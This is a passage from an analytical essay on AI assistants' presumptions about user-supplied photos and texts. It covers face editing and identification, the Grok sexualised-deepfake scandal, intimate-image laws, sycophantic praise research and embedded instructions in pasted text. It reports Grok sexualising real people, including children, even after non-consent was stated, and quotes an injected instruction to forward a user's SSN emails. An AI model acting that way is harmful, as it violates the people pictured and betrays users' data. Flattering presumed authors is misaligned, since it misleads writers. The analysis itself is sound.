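| Cropping | It removes the credit | It misleads people about the scene | Do it |
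| Restoring | Few, if the result stays private | The new face is partly invented | Do it and mention the guesswork |
| Restyling | The user publishes an adaptation | It ridicules or advertises | Do it, unless it deceives or degrades |
| Identifying the guests | None | It exposes them to a stranger | Decline to name anyone from the face |
| Altering clothing | Few | It exposes or sexualises them | Depends on the change |

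Users can do almost any cropping on a phone, so an assistant that crops a photograph for them adds little harm. A crop can still mislead. For example, cutting a man's wife out of a picture and leaving him with his arm round another guest can suggest something that didn't happen. But an assistant can't usually foresee this, and most people who crop a picture want a better composition. The same applies to brightening and tidying, unless tidying means removing a photographer's watermark.

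Restoration matters most for old pictures. Suppose the party took place in 1950 and the print has a tear across one guest's face. Both guests may be dead, and the family may have no way to trace the photographer. The copyright may well still exist, but a private repair does the photographer's heirs no obvious harm. The practical problem is accuracy, because the model can't recover a cheek missing from the print. It draws a plausible one instead, and the family should know that before they replace the original in an album.

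It is sensible to presume that the user has rights over the photograph if they want it restyled as a watercolour for a birthday card. The presumption is weaker if they want to sell the watercolour, because the sale could infringe the photographer's copyright, as in the Warhol case. Neither use is likely to embarrass the guests. A realistic version that shows one of them in handcuffs could damage that guest's reputation, even if the user owned the copyright and never made money from the edited version.

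**Altering clothing** covers everything from changing the colour of a tie to undressing someone. Copyright hardly matters here, because the person with the strongest objection is the one wearing the clothes. The assistant can change the tie and should refuse to sexualise anyone. Swimwear is harder because a woman might want to see herself in a bikini before she buys it, but a colleague could send the same photograph with the same request, and the assistant can't match the face to the user. If wrongly agreeing did twenty times as much harm as wrongly refusing, and none of that harm would have happened without the assistant, it should refuse when the chance that the user is not the person pictured is above about 5%. A general assistant should therefore probably decline and leave this task to services built for people trying on clothes.

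### Why some assistants edit faces they won't name

Identifying the guests is the only task in the table that doesn't change the picture, yet some assistants refuse it while accepting most edits. Anthropic tells developers that Claude won't name people in images. In 2024, it published instructions for Claude to behave as if it couldn't recognise faces, though Claude could accept a name from the user without confirming it. OpenAI also trained the first image-reading version of GPT-4 to refuse to identify people.

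It makes sense to treat editing a photograph differently from identifying the person in it, because the assistant adds different things in each case. A user who uploads a photograph of a stranger on a train already has the stranger's face. Brightening the photograph gives the user no new information, but a name could lead to the stranger's employer and home address. OpenAI's argument that the user already has the material therefore supports editing but not identification.

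Privacy law also treats identifying the person in a photograph differently from other uses of it. According to the GDPR's preamble, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that make it possible to identify a person uniquely. Using such data for identification is subject to much stricter rules. In Illinois, companies need written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim under that law about its suggestions for tagging friends. A company that lets people change the background of a portrait takes on far less legal risk than one that offers to identify the person in it.

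An assistant that refuses to name people in photographs won't tell a blind user which of her relatives are in a party photograph, though sighted people can see this at a glance. The refusal also protects people only from users who don't know them. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate already knows her name, so restrictions on editing have to protect her instead.

### How OpenAI changed its rules on uploaded faces

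OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 at first rejected uploads that contained realistic faces, to prevent deepfakes (fake pictures of real people), according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022). So OpenAI was presuming against every user, including people who uploaded photographs of themselves.

On 19 September 2022, OpenAI again allowed DALL·E users to edit photographs with faces. In its letter to users, reproduced in Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022), the company said people missed trying outfits and hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photographs. A reconstructive surgeon had told the company that he used DALL·E to help patients picture their results, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), published that month, OpenAI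 said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent content and had built new ways to detect misuse. By then, more than 1.5 million people were using DALL·E to create over two million images a day.

The content policy still prohibited users from uploading pictures of people without their consent. Gizmodo noted that it separately prohibited images that users had no legal rights to. OpenAI had recognised that copyright and consent were different, but it no longer enforced either rule by rejecting images with faces. It relied instead on the user's promise and on filters for the worst results.

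In March 2025 OpenAI built a much more capable image generator into ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the model could transform uploaded images and produce photorealistic results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* reports that the company relaxed several limits at the same time. OpenAI kept safeguards against realistic inappropriate pictures, especially of public figures, and strengthened its safeguards for children, which also covered uploaded images. Public figures could ask OpenAI to stop the model from depicting them. An opt-out like this treats people as consenting until they object. That is reasonable for a senator in a cartoon, but it would be useless to a party guest who doesn't know that someone has uploaded their picture.

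OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred people from using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They did not bar an obvious joke or a private edit that nobody could mistake for a real event.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a system card from April 2026, describes automatic checks on the request before the model generates anything, on the pictures the user uploaded, and on the result before the user sees it. These three checks can detect a sexual request or a violent picture, but not whether the person pictured agreed, because neither the prompt nor the pixels contain reliable evidence of that. OpenAI refuses the most harmful edits no matter who asks, and in effect presumes consent for the rest.

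This division matters more as edits get better. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), released in September, says that users can change a picture's setting or style while keeping more of its details, and that the company has added to its earlier safeguards. Keeping those details helps a family who want their grandfather to look like himself in a restored photograph, but it also makes a false picture of him more convincing.

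Google and xAI had published similar prohibitions before 2026. Google's December 2024 policy for generative AI prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery and deceptive impersonation, but allowed exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. In January 2025 xAI's acceptable use policy barred users from depicting real people "in a pornographic manner", but a year later its chatbot was producing sexualised pictures of real people in vast numbers.

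### The Grok image-editing scandal

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and users of the social network X can give it instructions in public posts. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that let them alter real photographs, including ones other people had posted, without those people's permission. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, users could have Grok remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. Some of the people pictured were children.

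#### The scale

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days and classified them with the help of an AI tool. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which suggests a total of about three million, or 190 a minute. The *New York Times* separately estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

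CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes "at least" 23,000, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum. It corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. If the sample was random, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any errors in judging people's ages would add to the uncertainty.

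The number of people whom Grok sexualised against their will remains unknown, because the count of three million images was not limited to photographs edited without consent. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as those in sexual positions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the researchers did not look at the prompts, so they couldn't separate altered photographs from pictures that Grok had generated from text. Some users presumably uploaded pictures of themselves.

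#### What xAI and X changed

X's first response was to blame users. In early January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning may deter some people, but any punishment comes only after the picture exists.

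On 9 January xAI limited editing of existing images to paying users. Payment may help a company trace someone who breaks the law, but it does not show whether the woman in the photograph agreed. Engadget said the change merely turned the problem into a premium feature. On 14 January X added technical restrictions on editing images to undress real people.

These restrictions didn't fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June 2026 *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By October the company, then called SpaceXAI,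 had also stopped UK users of the separate Grok service from viewing, generating or sharing pornography.

#### Regulators

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom reported in October that it had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X's moderators responded. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must publish a provisional view and let X reply before making a final decision.

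The European Commission was investigating X under the Digital Services Act and had not reached a decision by early December. Clubic reports that SpaceX, in documents for its stock market listing, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. The company made this estimate for investors, and it doesn't show that any claim will succeed.

#### What the scandal says about presuming consent

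Grok edited other people's photographs as if users had the right to alter them, even when users asked it to undress the person pictured. No right over the file could justify that edit, whether the user had taken the photograph or found it on X.

The harm was also worse because users could give Grok a stranger's photograph with very little effort, and X published the results to a large audience. OpenAI's tools also let people edit photographs without proof of consent, but the company had long filtered sexual results. The scandal is therefore weak evidence against presuming consent to someone's party photograph being brightened. It is much stronger evidence that a provider needs to exclude some edits from the presumption and make the tool block them, since xAI's written policy already prohibited pornographic pictures of real people.

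The most damaging finding, from Reuters, is that Grok continued even after users said the people pictured had not consented. This suggests indifference to those people rather than a mistaken presumption of consent.

### Laws on intimate images

By December 2026, laws in the United States, the UK and the EU dealt with sexual pictures that people make from ordinary photographs. These laws all depend on whether the person pictured consented, not on who owns the photograph, but they apply at different stages.

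| Law | Making the picture | Publishing the picture | Duties of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Take It Down Act | Not covered | A crime, with conditions | Platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request |
| England and Wales: sexual offences law | A crime | A crime | Separate duties under the Online Safety Act |
| EU: AI Act ban | Covers deployers who use AI for this purpose | Left to other laws | Providers may not offer systems made for this, or systems without adequate safeguards |

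#### The United States

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic forgery made with AI. For pictures of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

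The Act doesn't prohibit a man from making a sexual picture of a colleague and keeping it, and if the picture is published, the Act relies on her to find it. An assistant that returns a picture in a private conversation may also not be the kind of platform that has to run a removal service. Other US laws, including state laws and those on child sexual abuse material, may still apply.

#### The United Kingdom

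Sharing an intimate picture of someone without their consent has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024, even if the picture only appears to show them. A separate offence of creating such a picture, or asking someone to create one, came into force in February 2026. A user who reasonably believes that the person consented does not commit this offence. The definition of an intimate picture is broader than the American one because it can include pictures of people wearing only underwear.

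In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

#### The European Union

The EU went furthest in regulating the tools themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". The ban, which took effect on 2 December, also covers video, audio and child sexual abuse material.

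Under this wording, only the person pictured can consent, not the photographer or a user who isn't in the picture. Agreeing to pose nude for one photograph does not mean agreeing to a new version of it. A company that builds a system specifically for making intimate pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured, and a box that the user ticks would hardly provide that.

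A provider of a general image editor breaks the ban only if the prohibited pictures are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system, without significant technical changes to it, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and correct reported misuse. The preamble lists refusal training, filters and monitoring as examples of safeguards. A provider can therefore comply even if someone occasionally bypasses its filters, but it can't answer a complaint with only a promise in its terms of service.

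The ban on using such systems applies only to deployers who intend to produce this material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act therefore leaves most individuals who alter pictures of former partners or classmates to national criminal law.

Many of Grok's pictures would probably fall outside this EU ban, which covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity. The preamble excludes realistic partial nudity that doesn't reveal those parts. A picture that puts a politician in a bikini may be humiliating, and CCDH would have counted it, but the ban would not normally cover it. Developers who refuse such edits are doing more than the ban requires.

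Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum is the higher of the two for large companies and, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

Enforcement had barely begun when NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites remained accessible in the EU. On 2 December, the Commission had asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. These requests can lead to formal investigations but don't imply that a company has broken the law, as Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* notes. The Commission's guidelines on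 the ban were still a draft, open for comments until 8 January 2027.

#### Denmark's proposal

The Danish government proposed a broader right in 2025. Its bill would use copyright law to let people object when others publish realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. Unlike the intimate-image laws, this right could help a guest whose photo someone had realistically edited to show them in handcuffs. The right would belong to the person imitated, not the photographer.

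### Family pictures, journalism and satire

Strict rules on faces would stop many people from editing pictures that matter to them. OpenAI's 2022 letter is good evidence of this, because the company had tried a near-total ban and listed the people it had inconvenienced. One was a surgeon whose patients could have consented, but a tool that rejects every face can't take consent into account.

Filters for sexual content can also catch harmless edits. In *Image Generation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the system would refuse to remove a stranger from the background of a holiday photograph because the user's girlfriend had bare shins. The user had tested this only lightly, and OpenAI may since have changed its filters. Even so, a filter should compare the result with the original, because removing the stranger doesn't sexualise the girlfriend if she is no more exposed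 than before.

The EU ban depends on that comparison. It doesn't cover changes to the background, contrast or brightness of an existing picture, even an intimate one, as long as the edit neither exposes more of the body nor changes the sexual activity shown. The preamble also leaves room for medical uses and for clothing try-ons that expose no intimate parts. Brightening the party photograph clearly falls outside the ban.

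Journalists need some edits that the people pictured haven't approved. An editor may crop a minister out of a group, or blur a protester's face to protect him from the police. A ban limited to undressing people in images does little harm to this work. The refusal to identify faces is a more serious obstacle, for instance to a reporter trying to name a soldier in a video of a killing. But a general assistant that identified faces for her would also do so for a stalker, and she can use specialist tools instead. She would need to check any match with witnesses anyway, since a wrong one could put an innocent man in danger.

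Satire is the strongest case against the ban, because satirists are often deliberately cruel and their targets would never consent. Satirists can still do most of what they do now, such as drawing a president naked in a cartoon or making a realistic picture of him dressed as a baby. They lose only realistic pictures of a real person's intimate parts or sexual activity. The EU acknowledges in the regulation's preamble that this interferes with freedom of expression, but defends the ban as narrowly limited to realistic pictures of identifiable people made without their consent.

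Refusing to make realistic nudes of public figures probably makes some political satire less effective. But an exception for public figures would be easy to abuse. Researchers found politicians, musicians and actors among the people Grok had sexualised, and anyone who made those pictures could have called them satire. A politician's public role exposes her record and conduct to ridicule, and a cartoonist can attack both without a fake photograph of her body.

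## Presuming that the user wrote the text

An assistant can brighten a photograph without deciding whether the user took it, but it can easily reply to a text as if the user wrote it, for example by praising "your argument" or asking what "you" meant in the last paragraph. Assuming that the user wrote the text is separate from presuming that the user has rights over it.

A person can own a text without having written it, or write one without owning it, as when a company owns a speech that a freelancer wrote for its chairman. Rights determine whether a user may publish a translation, while authorship mostly determines whether the user can explain an odd sentence or will feel hurt by criticism of it. An assistant that wrongly presumes rights may harm a third party, but if it wrongly presumes authorship, the user usually gets a reply meant for somebody else.

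In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the right to provide a text, but doesn't tell it to assume that they wrote it. Copyright law presumes that the person named on a work is its author, but an unsigned essay has no name on it. An assistant also has less need for this presumption, because it can usually do the task without knowing who wrote the text. For example, feedback that the second paragraph repeats the first is useful whether or not the user wrote the essay.

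### "Make this better" from four people

Suppose a user pastes in an unsigned essay on the French Revolution and types "make this better". The essay contains the sentence "Bread was expensive in 1789, which proves that economics causes all revolutions."

If the user is the student who wrote the essay, she wants a better mark and her teacher wants her to learn. A good reply corrects her grammar, points out that one example can't prove a claim about every revolution, and leaves her to repair the argument. A complete rewrite would give her a better essay but might get her into trouble.

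A teacher who is marking the essay probably wants better comments to give the student, so the assistant should list the weaknesses in order of importance, in words a fifteen-year-old could follow. The teacher has little use for a polished version, since he isn't going to hand it in, and he doesn't need encouragement about an essay he didn't write.

An editor at a magazine that has accepted the essay needs thorough changes to the prose, but she has to keep the writer's voice and opinions. The assistant should show her each change and suggest questions for the writer, such as whether he means all revolutions. It shouldn't quietly weaken the claim, because she may have no right to change the opinions he expresses.

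The fourth user copied the essay from a website and wants it to look different before he submits it. If the assistant knows this, it should decline to reword the essay. It could offer to help him quote the original properly or plan his own essay.

All four users send the assistant the same three words. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI tells the assistant to give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. For this essay, a robust answer would be a light edit with a list of the main changes and a comment on the word "proves". It would discuss the text without mentioning the writer. The student, the teacher and the editor could use this answer, but the fourth user would gain little from it because most of the sentences would still match the website.

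Anyone who wants a heavier rewrite can ask for one, and the assistant will often learn more about the purpose from the second request. But an honest writer who wanted a full rewrite has to ask twice.

### Praise for the presumed author

An assistant that assumes the user wrote the text may also judge it too kindly. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways.

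In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how an AI assistant's feedback on a text changes with what the user says about it. They first asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on solutions to maths problems, 300 arguments and 400 poems, without any hint of the user's view. They then asked again, adding a sentence in which the user said they had written the text, had not written it, liked it or disliked it. GPT-4 compared each new comment with the original and chose the more positive. If the added sentence made no difference, the new comment would be chosen about half the time.

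The assistants often gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to have written or liked the text. Language models had generated all the poems and arguments, so no user had written them. The researchers had asked for arguments with serious logical errors.

It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from authorship, because the study's summary measure combines claims of authorship with statements of liking. Suppose the new comment was more positive 70% of the time after "I wrote this" and 45% after "I did not write this", but 90% after "I really like this" and 5% after "I really dislike this". The combined measure would show a gap of 55 points, but the gap for authorship alone would be 25. The comparison also doesn't show whether the kinder comment left out a fault or only described it more gently.

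The assistants also tended to accept false claims about other people's authorship. Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then credited them to the wrong poets in 300 requests for analysis. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it. They might well have accepted a user's false claim to be the poet just as readily.

#### Newer evidence

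These models are long out of date, and no published test appears to have repeated the comparison between "I wrote" and "I did not write" on the leading models of 2026. Researchers have studied praise much less than agreement with factual errors. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered models giving in to a user's mistake about something verifiable. Only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and one covered subtler forms such as lowering standards.

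The benchmark *Syco-bench* addresses a closely related question. One of its four tests measures whether a model favours an idea more when it is attributed to the user than when it is attributed to someone else. Models differed substantially. Results on the four tests were only weakly related, so a model that resists a user's delusions may still favour the user's ideas.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured excessive praise in newer models, including GPT-5.4. The most common kind, treating ordinary remarks as unusually insightful, appeared in 17% to 43% of responses, depending on the model. Asking for an evaluation increased excessive praise in every model. One explanation the paper offers is that such requests lead models to assume the user wants reassurance. That assumption would make most sense if the user wrote the text, but teachers and editors also ask for evaluations.

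The wording of the request may also matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no sycophancy when users asked a question. When users stated the same claim instead, the sycophancy score was 24 percentage points higher. This suggests that "Is this essay convincing?" will get a more honest answer than "I think this essay is convincing", though the test concerned claims, not essays.

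Presuming that the user wrote the text explains only some of a model's warmth. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), models reviewed conference papers, a task in which the user is normally not the author. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

Who a model thinks wrote a text can also change its opinion of the text when there is nobody to please. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had AI models choose between passages by people and by AI. They chose the AI's passage about 50% of the time without labels, 40% when it was labelled as AI-authored and 63% when it was labelled as human-authored. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that four models agreed less with statements when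 told that a Chinese person had written them. Presuming that the user wrote an essay could therefore raise or lower a model's opinion of it, depending on who the model thinks the user is.

The author may be the assistant itself, since some students ask ChatGPT to improve an essay it generated earlier. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models scored a text 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a label named them as its author. But *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no clear favouritism when models revised drafts they had actually written. They rejected 15% of good corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20%, a difference that could be due to chance.

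#### How much flattery matters

Too much praise may make writers revise less. In an experiment reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who received mildly flattering feedback added about 7 words to their drafts on average, while those who received objective feedback added about 15. But the final drafts did not differ significantly in quality. The sessions were short, about three exchanges per task, so they provide little evidence of how a novelist would be affected by a year of being told that every chapter is brilliant.

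Developers can instruct a model to flatter less, but this can make it too harsh. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a small Llama model scored 49% for positive feedback, and that instructions against sycophancy reduced this to 25% or 35%, depending on the wording. If this is the measure that Sharma and colleagues used, 50% is neutral, and the instructions made a fairly neutral model too harsh.

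Some difference in tone is reasonable. A good teacher discussing a student's essay is more tactful with the student than with a colleague, but names the same faults to both. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues reliably recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about whether softened feedback was. A test of presumed authorship should therefore record which faults the model mentions as well as how warm it sounds.

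Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced writing problems into 1,300 stories for *Help Me Write a Story* and found that models often missed the biggest problem in a story. Researchers could give a model the same stories with "I wrote this", "my student wrote this" or no statement about authorship, and test whether it misses the planted problem more often when the user claims to be the author.

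### When an assistant remembers the wrong person's facts

Some assistants, including ChatGPT, can carry facts about a user from one conversation into later ones. If such an assistant assumes that the "I" in a pasted text is the user, the mistake could affect later conversations too.

Suppose a teacher pastes in a pupil's university application and asks an AI assistant to check the spelling. The application mentions that the pupil has had diabetes since she was twelve. The assistant corrects the spelling but also stores the diagnosis as a fact about the teacher. When he asks for a cake recipe weeks later, it gives him one without sugar, and he may never work out why. The pupil's diagnosis is also now in his account, where she can't see or delete it.

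The assistant might also store a wrong guess about the user. According to *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), earlier research found that language models can infer students' identities from their essays. If the assistant presumed that a teacher had written his pupil's essay, it could conclude from the grammar that he was still learning English and simplify everything it wrote for him.

A developer could measure these risks by pasting in first-person essays full of invented facts and then asking, in a new conversation, what the assistant knows about the user. A cautious memory feature would save only what users say about themselves outside the pasted text.

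### Instructions inside a pasted text

OpenAI's Model Spec already separates the user's own words from pasted text when it comes to instructions. Quoted text, images and attached files have "no authority by default". Authority here means the power to direct the assistant, not the right to use the material. If an attached report contains the sentence "Translate this page into French", the assistant should treat that sentence as part of the report and not translate anything. The first draft of the Model Spec had a similar rule, which Mowshowitz praised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

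OpenAI presumes that the user has rights over a pasted text but does not presume that the instructions in it come from the user. These rules are consistent because what the assistant may do with a text is a separate question from whose instructions it should follow. A translator can translate a ransom note for the police without obeying its demands. The same is true when the user wrote the text. A novelist who pastes in her own chapter, in which a character shouts "Burn every copy!", isn't asking the assistant to delete her files.

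Presuming that users have rights over the text they provide gives the assistant one less reason to refuse their request, and ignoring instructions embedded in that text keeps a stranger from changing the request. If the assistant ignores an embedded instruction that the user wanted followed, the user has to send another message, but if it follows a planted one, it might send private emails to a criminal.

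Users can tell the assistant to follow instructions in a text, for instance by writing "follow the attached style guide". Sometimes this is implied. OpenAI expects a coding assistant that is adding a feature to follow the project's README file and relevant comments in the code. It is less clear whether an assistant editing a student's essay should follow her supervisor's margin comment to "cut to 500 words", because she may have decided to ignore it.

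#### Where the pasted text ends

The rule is easiest to apply when the user attaches the text as a file or puts it in quotation marks. But people often paste text straight into a message, with nothing to separate it from the rest of the message.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with an email summarising an article and pastes in five tips on productivity. A "P.S." after the tips contains an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to another address. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary, point out the strange instruction and ask whether the user meant it.

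The assistant should try to infer where pasted text begins and ends, and treat that text as if the user had put it in quotation marks. OpenAI considers this especially important when the message is so long that the user may have missed an instruction in it, or when following the instruction could do irreversible harm.

The source of an ordinary instruction is harder to identify. If an essay ends with "Add a paragraph about the role of women", that line could be the user's request or a teacher's comment copied with the essay. The assistant can reasonably add the paragraph and say that it took the line as a request, because the user can easily delete the paragraph. An instruction to email the essay to an examiner would require more caution, because the user couldn't easily undo the result.

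Models don't reliably ignore instructions in attached files, which should be the easy case. ICML's organisers relied on this weakness when they hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI.

### Student work

An assistant usually can't tell whether improving a student's essay is honest help or misconduct, even if it knows that the student wrote every word. That depends on whether the essay counts towards a grade, what help the course allows and whether the student will disclose the assistant's help, and the essay normally contains none of this information.

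The rules can depend on details such as an assignment's word limit. Oxford University generally prohibits students from using human proofreaders for work with a limit under 10,000 words. For longer work, a proofreader may correct spelling and punctuation but not rearrange passages or change the argument. In the UK, the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, requires pupils to acknowledge any use of AI in coursework and to keep a copy of what it produced. Other institutions ban AI for some assignments and encourage it for others.

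Students who write with a language model may not know whether the result is still their own work. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), 25% of the students who had unlimited access to a model said they would submit the essay as their own, and the other 75% were unsure. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on a model felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without one. The order of work may also affect whether people feel like the author. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for writing replies to people who seek mental health support online, one participant felt most like the author when they drafted the reply themselves and then used the tool to improve it.

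Software can't reliably recover a student's contribution from the finished text. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tested a method that scores how much a human contributed to an AI-assisted article. The researchers hid eight identifiers in the prompts, which the models mostly copied into the articles. In one set of results, the same articles averaged 0.85 when scored with the full prompt and 0.15 when scored with only the visible request. A university and an AI provider could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same essay if only one of them had the full prompt.

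Teachers can learn more by questioning the student. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) tested this with researchers, who answered questions about their own papers and unfamiliar ones. On questions about reasons a paper had left unstated, they averaged 42 out of 100 for their own papers and 27 for the others. They found planted errors equally well in both, averaging 98. The gap on unstated reasons is useful evidence of authorship, but the researchers scored low even on their own papers, so a student who answers badly may still have written the essay.

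A school can also tell an assistant what it allows. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor for a fourteen-year-old and tells it to give hints, not answers. If the pupil tells the tutor to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. This works only while the pupil uses the school's tutor. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, so if the conversation shows that the essay is coursework, the chatbot can correct the errors, explain them, and mention that some courses restrict AI editing.

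## Asking, attestation, verification and other alternatives to presuming

When an assistant can't tell whose essay it has received, it could ask the user. The provider could also make users declare their rights before they upload anything, check those declarations, or compare uploads with a list of known works. Some services already do these things, mostly for video and voices.

### What a question costs and what it stops

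Suppose the assistant asks, "Do you have permission to publish a translation of this?" Let k be the loss to every user in time and annoyance, in the same units as the other losses. The question also stops a share d of the requests from users who lack authority, because some of them admit it or give up. The others lie or wrongly believe that they have permission.

Under the earlier formula, plain helping has an expected loss of u·a·h, the probability that the user lacks authority times the harm that the assistant then adds. Asking first changes the loss to k + (1 − d)·u·a·h. Asking is therefore better than plain helping when

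k < u·d·a·h.

The right-hand side is the harm that asking prevents. Asking must also have a lower expected loss than refusing. The expected loss from refusing is (1 − u)·r, where r is the loss from refusing an entitled user.

Suppose a user pastes in a Korean short story and asks for an English translation to post online. Suppose also that u is 20%, h is 10, a is one half and r is 1, and that the question stops 30% of unauthorised requests and is a twentieth as bad for a user as a refusal, so k is 0.05. All these figures are illustrative.

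| Policy | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 | 1.00 |
| Ask, and help unless the user admits having no permission | 0.05 + 0.7 × 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Refuse | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |

Asking the question prevents 0.30 units of harm and adds 0.05 to the expected loss, so it is much better than helping without asking but only slightly better than refusing. Refusing would be better if the question stopped 20% of unauthorised requests instead of 30%, which would raise the expected loss from asking to 0.85, or if one in ten entitled users gave up when asked, which would add 0.08.

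Asking about rights before proofreading is a waste of time. With the earlier figures for an unsigned essay and the same values of k and d, asking would prevent 0.0075 units of harm but impose a burden nearly seven times as large.

Nobody has published a measurement of d, and it would probably fall over time as people learned which answer gets them the translation. The question should work best on careless people, such as a parent who copied a stranger's photograph for a school newsletter without thinking about the photographer. A dishonest user will type "yes", but the provider then has a record of the lie, so the user will find it harder to claim an honest mistake later.

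Whether asking slows the user down depends on the task. "Is this your own essay, or are you marking it?" may save the user time, because the answer changes what kind of feedback is useful. But if an assistant is translating a folder of documents overnight, a single question could hold up the work until morning.

### OpenAI's rule against screening questions

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says the assistant should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the task, the assistant should normally assume the best and comply. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre without suggesting that they want to build it. The assistant should do the calculation and may add a note about safety, but asking "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" is a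 violation.

The rule probably extends to questions about ownership, though its literal wording covers only intent. Whether the author agreed to a translation is a fact about the past, not about what the user plans to do with it. But in its comment on the bomb example, OpenAI says more broadly that the assistant "shouldn't ask questions to determine whether to refuse or comply". That would rule out "Did you write this?" if the assistant meant to refuse anyone who answered no. OpenAI also tells the assistant to presume that users have the necessary rights, which leaves it little reason to ask. OpenAI mentions no change to the rule in its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions.

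The rule still allows questions whose answers only affect how the assistant helps. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the personal phone number of Toronto's mayor. The assistant declines, then invites the user to explain why they want to get in touch so it can suggest an official channel. By the same reasoning, an assistant could ask whether a translation is for private reading or for publication, and mention the author's permission only if it is for publication.

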